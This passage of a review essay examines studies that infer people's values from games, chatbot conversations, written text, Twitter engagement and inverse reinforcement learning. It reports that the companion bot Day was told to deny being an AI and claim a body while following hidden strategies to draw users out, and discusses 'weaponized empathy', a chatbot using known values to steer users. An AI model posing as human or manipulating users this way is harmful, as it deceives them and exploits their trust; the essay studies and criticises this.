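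The results make the omission more serious. With the tables alone, the model was about as accurate as a coin toss, even though the tables described each player's usual behaviour online. Accuracy rose by 30 percentage points when the researchers added documents that contained no further facts about any player. The description of the game could have helped by explaining what a choice in a given scenario meant. The introduction to anthropology may have helped the model connect players' choices with their memories and fears, as the researchers believe. But the extra material may only have changed how often the model said "no".

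Swapping the profiles would help separate these explanations. If the model predicted Ines's answers almost as well from Marek's profile as from her own, it would mostly be using what the players had in common. Testing other instructions would also help, because the prompt asked for an account of each player's digital literacy and habits, which may have mattered more than the anthropology. A newer model might also make better use of the bare tables, so that any framing would add less.

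### Was playing better than asking?

De Ninno and colleagues conclude that their method provides richer data than structured interviews or questionnaires. But their study can't show that the game works better than asking people directly, because they didn't give a separate group an interview or a questionnaire and use the results to predict the same ten answers.

The nearest comparison comes from the 2025 version. The researchers turned each game scenario into a yes-or-no question, inferred the players' answers from their actions in the game, and checked these inferences against the diaries. From this list of answers, the anthropological model predicted 63% of the later answers correctly, compared with 80% from the full tables. A basic version of the model predicted 41% correctly from the same list.

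This suggests that the notes contained useful information beyond the choices. But the list was a stripped-down record of the game, and nobody had answered the questions on it, so its poor result is little evidence of how well a good questionnaire would do.

The notes also contained much self-report. Players described their character, explained their reasons in the diary and talked afterwards about what they did in real life. G06, for instance, said that they regularly used the university's public Wi-Fi without concern. This bears directly on the question about the airport, and an interviewer could have learned it in a minute by asking. The 17-point advantage of the full tables may therefore be evidence for asking people about their reasons and habits, although the game may have prompted players to mention things they would otherwise have forgotten.

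Researchers could compare how well they can predict the same answers from three sets of notes: only what players did during the game, only what they said in the discussion, and both. They could also interview a separate group about online habits for as long as the game lasted. This would be a demanding comparison, because the language-model interviews that best predicted decisions were also about the same subject as those decisions.

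### Did the players act as they would in life?

Players were probably responding in part to the game itself. Those who ignored the first message or refused to touch the computer risked missing the story, so someone who would delete a suspicious email at home might follow it here out of curiosity. The researchers list curiosity among the influences on several scenarios, but they argue that realistic scenarios, emotional involvement and the absence of winning or losing encouraged players to respond thoughtfully. This is plausible, but players can still want to find out what happens next in a game they can't win or lose.

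Group pressure is harder to separate from the players' values. G04 often deferred to the others, so some of G04's recorded choices may reflect the group's values more than G04's own. De Ninno and colleagues regard this influence as part of moral reasoning, which they think people carry out together. That is a fair reply if an assistant will help a family decide, but less convincing if it acts for Ines alone. Players also recorded in their diaries whether they agreed with the others, which helps distinguish their own values from the group's influence.

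The researcher who ran the game also took the field notes and organised the data, and could have influenced both the play and its interpretation. De Ninno and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but note that the players' diaries and personal stories provide other perspectives. They propose an automated game master for future studies. They also concede that ten people with a similar cultural background are too few to show that the method works elsewhere.

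The game may also have changed the players. G06 learned about the dangers of public Wi-Fi while playing, then answered the question about the airport only days later. A "no" might reflect a lasting concern for privacy or a lesson that would soon fade. Repeating the questions after a few months would help distinguish the two.

De Ninno and colleagues treated the players' answers as the truth about their preferences, citing established practice in software engineering. But the answers record only what people said they would do. Someone who says she would never open a suspicious attachment may open one when she is tired and it seems to come from her boss. The study used a largely implicit method to predict the results of an explicit one, so it remains unclear whether the results of either match how people behave.

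### Digital games

A *serious game* is a game with a purpose beyond entertainment, such as teaching, training or collecting data. *Serious Games and AI* (2023), by Pérez, Castro and López, argues that games can make research more enjoyable, encourage empathy and lower inhibitions. Researchers have used games to study trust, cooperation and preferences for charitable donations. Lower inhibitions could help people reveal what they would hide on a questionnaire, but could also lead them to try things they would never do in real life. According to Pérez and colleagues, one of the hardest problems in the field is demonstrating that results from games are as valid as those from traditional methods. They add that most experiments have small and biased datasets.

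Liao and Muller had hoped that digital games would collect stories about values on a large scale, and suggested *The Sims*, a game about everyday life, as a model. They also describe an online experiment at MIT in which people judged moral dilemmas about vehicles and created new ones for others to judge. *Serious Games for Ethical Preference Elicitation* (Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), which De Ninno and colleagues cite, proposes a digital game closer to their own aims that uses AI agents to elicit players' ethical preferences. De Ninno and colleagues say the paper doesn't explain how to analyse the resulting data.

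Language models can already act as game masters and play characters such as the concierge, so thousands of people could go through the same scam. If each of them played alone, group pressure would largely disappear, but so would the arguments and shared stories that gave the researchers much of their information about why people chose as they did. If points were added to keep solitary players interested, players may choose whatever scores best.

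## Inferring values from a month of ordinary chat

Many people already tell chatbots about their day, whereas researchers have to set up a game, and its players know they are being recorded. Yun and colleagues tested whether a language model could infer people's values from such everyday conversations. Twenty people chatted for about a month with a companion bot called Day. Another model then filled in the PVQ-RR on each person's behalf, and the researchers compared its 57 answers with the person's own. They also showed participants the results in interviews and asked for their reactions.

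The participants were in their twenties, came from 15 cultural backgrounds and had heard of the study through the researchers' contacts. They had to chat at least eight times for five minutes, which makes 40 minutes, but on average they spent 3.3 hours and sent 159 messages. Their subjects included a rodeo, Thai food, video games and burnout. (The "month" varied a good deal. One person's first and last chats were seven days apart, another's 52.)

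### What the bot was trying to find out

Day's basic prompt told it to be a good friend, bring up new topics and never admit to being an AI. It also told Day to say it had a body that eats, sleeps and feels pain. The prompt didn't mention values, so Yun and colleagues argue that any values in the chats came up naturally.

Day also had instructions beyond this basic prompt. At the start of a session, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the person's earlier messages and wrote a strategy, which the software added to Day's prompt. Under one version of its instructions, Gemini had to identify the person's "core motivations, fears, values" and topics that Day could explore in more depth. Under the other, it had to identify parts of the person's life that Day didn't know about yet. Neither version had Day ask people what they valued, so the procedure is still implicit, but it drew people out more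 than a passive chatbot would.

Day also interpreted what people told it. In one published message, it suggests to someone who has always supported others that they don't know how to receive praise, and asks whether this is why they are afraid to hear what their partner sees in them. If the person agrees, a model reading the log later will have trouble telling the person's own view of themselves from Day's.

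In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) studied the same bot with 22 adults, including 19 of these 20. They told participants about the strategies only in the final interviews. Some had felt pushed when Day kept returning to one subject. Learning about the strategies pleased some participants and disenchanted others.

### How closely the model matched the questionnaire

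The model matched the person's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. If both had answered at random, choosing evenly among the six options, they would have matched exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. The model was off by at least three points about 16% of the time. Three points is the distance between "not like me" and "like me".

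These figures seem to cover 21 people rather than 20, and the paper doesn't explain why. Each value has three portraits, so 20 people would produce 60 pairs of answers per value. But exact agreement for achievement was 46.0%, which is impossible with 60 pairs, since 27 matches would make 45.0% and 28 would make 46.7%. With 63 pairs, 29 matches make 46.0%, and every other agreement percentage in the paper's table also fits 63. The extra person can't have changed the results much, because leaving out any one respondent keeps overall exact agreement between 26.6% and 31.6%, and agreement within one point between 61.8% and 66.8%.

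Raw agreement can be high when a model knows nothing about the individual. Suppose half of a group answers 5 to a portrait and half answers 6, and the model hands out 5s and 6s by tossing a coin. It will be within one point every time. *Weighted kappa* corrects for this by asking whether the model's answers are closer to the right person's than they would be to a random person's:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared distance between paired answers / average squared distance expected by chance)

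Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the coin-tossing model would score about 0. In the study, kappa ranged from 0.01 to 0.48. The table shows seven of the 19 values.

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa | Alpha, people | Alpha, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
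| Benevolence: caring | 47.6% | 76.2% | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Power: resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| Security: societal | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Self-direction: thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

For independent thinking, the model was within one point in 75% of cases but no better than chance at telling people apart. Humility had the highest kappa, despite having fewer exact matches than average. Across all 19 values, kappa averaged about 0.25. With so few people, the order of the values in the middle of the range could easily change in another sample.

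### Why the overall correlation flatters the model

Yun and colleagues also report a rank correlation of about 0.58 between the model's scores and people's own scores, aggregated by value. A rank correlation compares two orderings and equals 1 when they are identical. This result looks much better than the kappas, but it partly measures something easier.

In most of the 49 groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch studied, people put caring near the top and wealth near the bottom. Imagine a program that has never read a word from anybody and gives everyone the same ranking of five values:

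| Value | Program's ranking | Ines | Marek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Self-direction | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Security | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Tradition | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Wealth | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Its rank correlation is 0.8 with Ines and 0.9 with Marek, yet it does not show how they differ. Averaging many people's scores before correlating them makes this problem worse, because individual differences then mostly cancel out.

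The study gives no figure for such a program, so nobody can say how much of the 0.58 came from reading the chats. Swapping the profiles would help answer this, as with the role-playing game. If the model's profile of Ines correlated with Marek's questionnaire almost as well as with her own, the profile would mostly be describing young adults in general. Yun and colleagues present their figures as descriptive benchmarks. They were mainly studying how people react to a model's profile of them, and they say that a person's approval of the profile doesn't show that it is accurate.

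### Consistent answers can be wrong

The model's answers had a median alpha of 0.78, slightly higher than the 0.72 for the participants' own answers. Yun and colleagues suggest that value assessments from chats can therefore be about as internally consistent as those from a questionnaire, at least for roughly half of the values.

A model can easily give consistent answers to three similar questions when it bases them all on the same log. If it infers that Ines doesn't care about her country's security, all three answers will probably reflect that. For societal security, the model's alpha was 0.79 but its kappa was 0.08, even though both sets of answers were consistent enough to agree far more closely.

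For independent thinking, a kappa near zero is weak evidence about the model. The participants' own answers had an alpha of only 0.18, so the questionnaire barely distinguished them from one another on this value, and there was little for the model to detect.

### Sounding like someone

The interviews included two blind tests, and using the chats worked best in one of them. Participants first read four unlabelled answers to each of five questions and rated how much each answer was like them, from 1 to 6. A model wrote one answer based on the person's chats, one based on their 19 questionnaire scores, one based on random scores, and one as the opposite of the person in the chats. Two questions, about wealth and about community versus individual freedom, were the same for everyone. The other three were ones participants said they would ask a potential friend, such as "What does love mean to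 you?"

| Basis of the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Own questions | Overall likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 | 77% |
| Questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 | 73% |
| Random scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 | 51% |
| Opposite | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 | 35% |

The likeness column converts the ratings so that 1 becomes 0% and 6 becomes 100%, so 77% is a converted rating, not the share of answers the model got right. An agreeable answer based on random numbers got 51%. The gap between chats and questionnaire is about 0.2 points on the six-point scale, while individual ratings typically varied by more than one point.

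The comparison also gave the chat-based answers an advantage unrelated to values. For those answers, the model had a profile of the person, shared memories and notes on how they communicated, while for the questionnaire-based answers it had only 19 numbers. Participants gave a single score for opinion and wording together, because people in the pilot tests judged both at once. Someone could therefore give a high rating to an answer that used their favourite phrases but misrepresented their view, or a low rating to an accurate answer that didn't sound like them.

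Several reactions suggest that voice and personal facts mattered. P8, who does research in digital humanities, found an answer personal because it mentioned national parks and a fear of heights. P16, a student of Korean literature, chose to ask about Myers-Briggs types. The chat-based answer named an introverted type, and she rated it 6 out of 6, although she considers herself an extrovert. She thought the mistake was fair because Day only knew her from a chatroom. Style may also have lowered the ratings of the opposite answers. In one published example, the opposite answer is in stiff academic prose, while the other three are chatty.

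Rewriting all four answers in the same plain style before anyone rated them would remove most of this problem. Asking separately "Is this what you think?" and "Is this how you would put it?" would also help. Participants often made this distinction in the explanations that Yun and colleagues examined, but the 77% and 73% figures still combine content and wording.

The second test used charts of the 19 values, so writing style could not affect the choice. Fifteen of the 20 participants preferred the chart from their questionnaire to the one from their chats. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time. The chats had done slightly better than the questionnaire in the first test, where style could affect the choice.

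Asking participants which chart they preferred favored the questionnaire. A participant who thinks of herself as generous will say so on the questionnaire and then prefer the chart that shows a generous person, whether or not she is generous. Her choice measures how well a chart matches her self-image, which the questionnaire recorded directly. Participants also compared each chart with an inverted version of itself, but inverting most people's values puts power at the top and caring at the bottom, which nearly anyone would reject. A chart of the average participant would have been a more demanding comparison.

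### Silence, kebabs and shame

After the chart test, participants could read the model's reasons for each of its 57 answers. These reasons explain many of the disagreements better than the statistics do.

P6, a doctoral student, had answered 5 to the portrait of someone who finds it important that their country is secure and stable. The model answered 2 for him, on the grounds that it wasn't something he thought about. He hadn't mentioned national security to Day, and the model treated his silence as indifference. P3, a history graduate preparing for law school, hadn't discussed the subject either, but the model gave him a 5, which matched his own answer. It had pieced this together from his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his interest in law. P3 was impressed. (A model that always answered 5 would have been right about both men.)

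Ordinary chat covers some parts of a person's life more than others. Of the 2,207 topics the software extracted, 23% concerned people and only 6% culture, and four participants had no cultural topics. The model still had to rate how much those four cared about tradition. It tended to rate tradition too low and self-direction too high. Yun and colleagues suspect that it picked up this bias from its training data, but the shortage of cultural topics could also have contributed. Comparing the errors for people who did and didn't talk about culture would help separate the two possible causes.

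The prompt caused part of the trouble because it required a score from 1 to 6 for every portrait, even when the chats contained no evidence. The model could only report low confidence in the number it chose. *Values in the Wild* (2025) describes a more cautious prompt for finding people's values in their conversations with a language model. It tells the model to count only values that the user actively expresses and to ignore factual requests and text that somebody else wrote, and it allows the answer "none". A profile made this way would have gaps, but an assistant could fill them by asking the user.

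Silence could be a sign that someone values privacy, though it is usually read as a sign that a person doesn't hold a value. If Ines minds who knows about her life, she may tell a chatbot very little about it, leaving the model with no evidence that she values privacy.

The model also inferred too much from small remarks. P1, another doctoral student, had answered 5 to the portrait of someone for whom being wealthy is important. The model answered 2, and its evidence included a cheap but good kebab he had eaten for lunch. He laughed and called the connection forced. The model's answers to the three wealth portraits were so inconsistent that their alpha was negative, meaning that a high answer to one tended to go with a low answer to another. Yun and colleagues suggest that the model was distinguishing between having the power that money brings, being rich, and showing off. If so, the participants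 mostly didn't make the same distinctions. The model may instead have based its answer to each portrait on a different small remark.

A model that avoided inferences like the one about the kebab would also miss some that participants expect it to make. P14 was surprised that the model gave him a 2 for caring about nature when he had answered 6. He had talked about meditation, and the connection seemed obvious to him. But many people who meditate have no special interest in the environment, so to someone else his inference looks much like the one about the kebab. Participants praised such inferences when they seemed right and called them overfitting when they didn't, and the study offers no rule for telling them apart beforehand.

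Other mistakes came from treating a feeling as a value. P10, a business analyst, had told Day that she exists as if she were embarrassed to exist. The model inferred that never being shamed was very important to her and answered 6 with 95% confidence. She had answered 3, explaining that she doesn't really care what other people think of her. P12 recognized that the model had interpreted the self-inflicted shame he described as a concern with public image. P19 enjoyed "psychoanalysing" Day and provoking reactions from it, so the model gave him a 5 for wanting power over people, but he had answered 2.

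These results come from 2025 models, and more capable models may make fewer such mistakes. Better reasoning would probably help most with P10 and P12, because the model had their words to work from, but it can't supply information that P6 never gave.

### Values in other kinds of writing

Researchers looked for values in free text well before chatbots could hold a conversation. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) asked 767 people to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and again about everything they had done in the past week. They also had the participants complete Schwartz's older questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey.

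A program then grouped words that tended to occur together into themes. It found 16 themes in the essays about values, such as faith, honesty and family, and 27 in the essays about behaviour. A person's score for a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it, so someone who used four empathy words in a 100-word essay scored 4% for empathy.

The themes matched the questionnaire only weakly, and most pairs of a theme and a value shared less than 1% of their variance. Some of the connections made sense, though. For instance, people who wrote more about religion rated tradition higher and self-direction lower. Boyd and colleagues concluded that questionnaires are inadequate for something as complex as values, and that free text predicts behaviour better.

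The first conclusion goes further than the evidence. A weak correlation between two measures doesn't show which one is inaccurate, and counting words in a short essay is a crude measure. Boyd and colleagues give the example of a person who wrote about honesty, hard work and a positive attitude, and whose questionnaire scores, they say, indicate no particularly strong values. But the centred scores include −1.72 for power and +0.88 for self-direction, which look like fairly definite priorities.

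The claim about behaviour has a different weakness, which is that each person wrote both essays at about the same time. Someone who likes to write about church may do so in both. Word counts will then link her values to her behaviour partly because of her writing habits, an advantage that questionnaire scores lack.

These essays were also explicit, since the instructions asked people to write about their values. The second half of the project was closer to what Yun and colleagues did, because it applied the themes to the status updates of more than 130,000 Facebook users. Only 1,260 of them had completed the values questionnaire, so for the rest, the researchers could check the updates only against other text.

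Language models handle context much better than word counts do, but agreeing with a text that is plainly about a value may still be weak evidence of a person's own values. *Value Portrait* (2025) tested this on two existing datasets of texts, each labelled with the value it expresses. People rated how similar a sample of the texts was to their own thoughts, and the researchers compared these ratings with the people's values. The correlations differed significantly from what the labels implied. For example, a text labelled "security" wouldn't necessarily appeal most to people who value security.

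*Value Portrait* therefore labels texts by the values of the people who identify with them. It collects replies to real questions, including some that people had put to chatbots and advice columns, and measures how agreement with each reply correlates with people's values. The same approach could have caught the mistake about the kebab. If people who mention cheap lunches value wealth as much as everyone else, a model should ignore the remark, even if the connection sounds natural.

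Inferring values from text is probably safer for groups than for individuals, because errors about individual posts partly cancel out. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) uses text to study the values of online communities, and offers its methods as a complement to surveys rather than a replacement. An assistant working for Ines can't rely on errors cancelling out across a group, because it is inferring one person's values.

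### When people side with the model

The agreement figures use the participants' own answers as the standard, but the model's reasons sometimes revealed mistakes in those answers. P2, who works in marketing, realised that she had misread the questions about leadership. P17 found that he had misunderstood some portraits, which the model had read as intended. P5 thought she had kept to the middle of the scale, which she considered a Korean habit, and said that next time she would answer more decidedly, as the model had. All of these disagreements would count as errors by the model.

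The questionnaire's wording also caused problems. P16 hesitated over the portrait about a secure and stable country because she wondered whether agreeing would make her sound like a Republican. This worry didn't affect the model that answered from her chats, but the model's answer also didn't show how she would have responded to a portrait without the political overtones.

Some participants thought the model had seen through them. P6 said that he had been talking himself into his choice of doctorate, and that his chats revealed a wish to be rich. He felt the model may have picked up what he really believed rather than what he wanted to believe. But he had also been quick to accept its mistake about national security. He had rated the subject as important, yet when he read that he never thought about it, he agreed that this was "really true". P9, a historian, answered 5 for caring about nature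 and got a 2 from the model. She found this fair because she wasn't doing much for the environment, but the portrait is about what is important to her, and she could care about nature without having done anything for it.

An observer couldn't tell P6's two concessions apart, because each time he read a fluent first-person explanation, partly in his own style, and changed his mind. At least for national security, Yun and colleagues call this *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. People can also be easily swayed without a machine, as when they defend the reverse of their own survey answers. To separate insight from persuasion, researchers could show some participants the model's reasons for its real score and others equally fluent reasons for a different score. If both groups moved towards whatever they read, their agreement would be worthless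 as evidence.

By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed AI can understand human values, and seven believed it can have them. Those 13 had just spent over an hour with a system whose answers, for most values, distinguished one participant from another only modestly better than chance.

### Weaponized empathy

Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot that knows what a user values but doesn't serve her interests sounds caring and understanding while it steers her behaviour or draws out information. If such a chatbot had learned from months of chat that Ines hates letting her patients down, it could sell her an expensive subscription by telling her how much more time she would have for them. That message would fit her values, so a system can match someone's values and still fail to look after her welfare.

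Yun and colleagues argue that a manipulative chatbot is harder to guard against than a manipulative person. A human manipulator usually wants something familiar, such as money, status or affection. He has a reputation to lose, and his face or voice may give him away. A chatbot's objectives come from its training and instructions, which the user can't see, and it risks nothing in the conversation. It seems human enough that people respond to it socially, but they have only its text to help them detect deception.

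This argument is partly speculative. The study had no hidden commercial aim, and nobody measured whether knowing a participant's values made Day more persuasive. The contrast with people is also a little overstated, since swindlers who work by letter or email don't show their faces either. But the study does offer the argument some support. Day posed as a human friend, followed strategies that participants didn't know about, and got them to talk for about five times as long as they had to. Afterwards, a model's account of their values persuaded several of them to revise their own.

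Yun and colleagues recommend keeping emotional support separate from suggestions about what to do, and letting users see a system's reasoning so that they can judge its intentions. Their results cast doubt on the second recommendation. Participants had full access to the reasoning, and reading it led P6 to abandon his answer. The researchers acknowledge that people who read the explanations still couldn't tell whose interests the explanations served.

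They therefore also propose adding "friction". An explanation would give reasons for and against its conclusion, state how uncertain it is, and link to the messages it relies on. P6 could then have seen that the argument that he didn't care about national security was not based on any messages. They also suggest that a system ask for the user's view before giving its own. Ines would then have recorded her own rating before reading the model's reasons, and could compare the two later, without the explanation in front of her.

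## Values inferred from clicks, choices and ratings

Most software has less evidence of a person's values than a month of chat, which contains her own words. It has data such as what she clicked, how long she lingered, or which of two things she picked. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour *revealed preferences* and preferences people report when asked *stated preferences*. Social media companies rank posts largely by revealed preferences, and on Twitter these have differed from users' stated preferences.

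### What Twitter's users saw and what they wanted

In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of the algorithm that February with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each person and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, to check whether people see angry tweets simply because they follow angry people.

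Participants then read all the tweets, about twenty per person, in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the algorithm's picks differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
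| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked, so their engagement did contain some information about what they wanted. For political tweets, however, they preferred a plain list of recent ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform, so a company that looked only at time spent would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

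Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on people's answers. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's top ten. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and happier than the algorithm's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility largely avoided this side effect.

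The simulation could only reorder about twenty tweets, roughly half of which the algorithm had chosen for engagement. A larger pool might have contained more civil tweets from opponents. Participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and the study covered a single period before Twitter became X.

Even the stated answers are preferences about tweets, which are only indirect evidence of values. Ines might say "no" to an angry tweet about hospital funding because she values harmony, or because she has just finished a hospital shift and is tired of thinking about hospitals.

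### Estimating rewards from choices

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the standard mathematical method for working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns to earn a high total. In the inverse method, the system observes behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. An assistant could then pursue the same rewards in situations where it has never seen the person act.

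People don't always choose what is best for them, so the method usually assumes only that they choose better options more often:

probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × reward)

The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. With two options, A and B, the formula becomes:

probability of A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

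Suppose Ines comes home from 30 late shifts. On 24 nights she eats a bag of crisps, and on six she goes straight to bed. She chose crisps 80% of the time, and solving the formula for the difference in reward gives:

β × (reward of crisps − reward of bed) = ln(0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.39

If β is 1, crisps are worth 1.39 more to her than going to bed, and if β is 2, they are worth 0.69 more. Her recorded choices fit a strong preference that she follows unreliably just as well as a weaker one that she follows more reliably, but either way she prefers crisps. In longer tasks, "reward" in the formula means the expected total, including whatever an action leads to later, so an algorithm can interpret Ines walking past her bedroom to the kitchen as a step towards getting crisps.

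### One record, two opposite rewards

The formula treats Ines's mistakes as random. But perhaps crisps tempt her when she is tired, and she would rather have gone to bed. A second model could add a number for this temptation to the reward of crisps at the moment of choice. With β = 1, both accounts fit the record perfectly:

| Account of Ines | Reward of crisps minus reward of bed | Temptation | Predicted share of nights with crisps |
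|---|---|---|---|
| She has good self-control and likes crisps | +1.39 | 0 | 80% |
| She has poor self-control and wants to sleep | −1.39 | +2.77 | 80% |

Data from another year of similar nights wouldn't show which account is right, because both predict the same behaviour on every one. Yet an assistant that orders her groceries should stock up on crisps if the first account is right and not buy them if the second is.

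Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into action and includes all of the person's biases. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces exactly that behaviour. Collecting more data does not solve the problem, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

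Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and on this measure three absurd explanations do extremely well:

- Ines wants nothing and just behaves as she does.
- At every moment, Ines wants to do exactly what she is doing.
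- At every moment, Ines wants to avoid what she is doing, and always fails.

Any complete explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and these three contain hardly anything else. A sensible explanation also has to describe her biases in detail, such as how irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. Sensible explanations are therefore probably longer than absurd ones, though the paper argues this part informally and calls it a conjecture.

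Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour doesn't even show whether Ines likes or dislikes something. Any explanation can be altered by reversing every reward and having the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones. The behaviour stays the same and the program barely gets longer.

An algorithm therefore needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and it can't get these from observation alone. People evidently have such assumptions, since friends who watched Ines eat crisps at midnight and then complain about being tired would probably agree on how to interpret her behaviour.

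Her complaint is also behaviour, however. It is evidence of what she wants only if she generally means what she says, and a strange enough planner could lead her to make the same complaint without meaning it. The argument therefore applies to questionnaires and interviews too, although sincerity is a more familiar assumption than any particular theory of why people snack at midnight. In practice, absurd explanations are less of a worry than pairs of plausible ones, like the two in the table, that call for opposite actions.

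### Putting human error into the model

One response is to supply the missing assumptions from psychology. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, used *hyperbolic discounting*, a well-known model of impatience in which a reward loses value with delay as follows:

present value = reward / (1 + *k* × delay)

If *k* is 1 and the delay is in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so she would now rather wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100. Similarly, Ines could decide at noon to go straight to bed that night and still be in the kitchen at midnight.

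Evans and colleagues wrote a program that uses a person's actions to calculate how probable different combinations of rewards, beliefs and degrees of impatience are. In one example, a simulated person goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without impatience infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, since temptation could explain the doughnuts, and this level of uncertainty seems reasonable given only three visits.

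Evans and colleagues also tested whether people reason in this way. They showed 120 people an imaginary diner's routes through a small map, including two earlier trips that suggested the diner preferred the café. When a later route led towards the café but ended at a doughnut shop, people rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation. The program's assumptions therefore resemble those people ordinarily make. The study could not test whether these assumptions are correct, because imaginary diners have no real preferences to check.

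An algorithm that assumes the wrong human bias can be badly wrong about what a person values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after losing sleep over it. An algorithm that attributes her behaviour to impatience might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

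"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (Shah et al., 2019) tested whether a neural network could learn people's biases from data. The method still assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the person is fairly good at those tasks or researchers already know the person's rewards for some of them. In simulations of people moving around a grid, learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned much less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss far outweighed the gain from learning the bias. Better networks could reduce the loss, but the method would still need the assumptions.

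Theoretical results on how much an imperfect model matters are also mixed. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that a tiny error in the model of a person can, in contrived cases, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a better model of Ines would give a better estimate of what she wants. The results for impatience are less encouraging. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically generally doesn't contain enough information to work out what would be best for them. Knowing which bias Ines has may therefore not be enough to work out what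 would be best for her.

An algorithm can also be wrong about what options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who picks a pack of peanuts at a supermarket, and a robot that may be wrong about what else she could have picked. In the worst case, the robot infers that she wants the opposite of what she really wants. Similarly, if some of the eleven apps in Ines's phone log won't open without her location, she was choosing between sharing it and not having the app, so her choice is poor evidence of how much she values privacy.

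### When longer sessions are worse

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) make a more specific assumption about error and apply it to online platforms. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

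Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful one. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next post automatically. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. At some point the thoughtful self has had enough and gets nothing more from the session, but the user leaves only at the first post that fails to hook the impulsive self. If each post hooks her with probability *p*, she will see this many unwanted posts on average:

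extra posts = *p* / (1 − *p*)

Suppose Ines wants to read ten posts on average, each worth 1.5 to her, and reading any post takes time she values at 1. Her benefit is then 15 minus the number of posts she reads.

| Probability that a post hooks her | Average posts read | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

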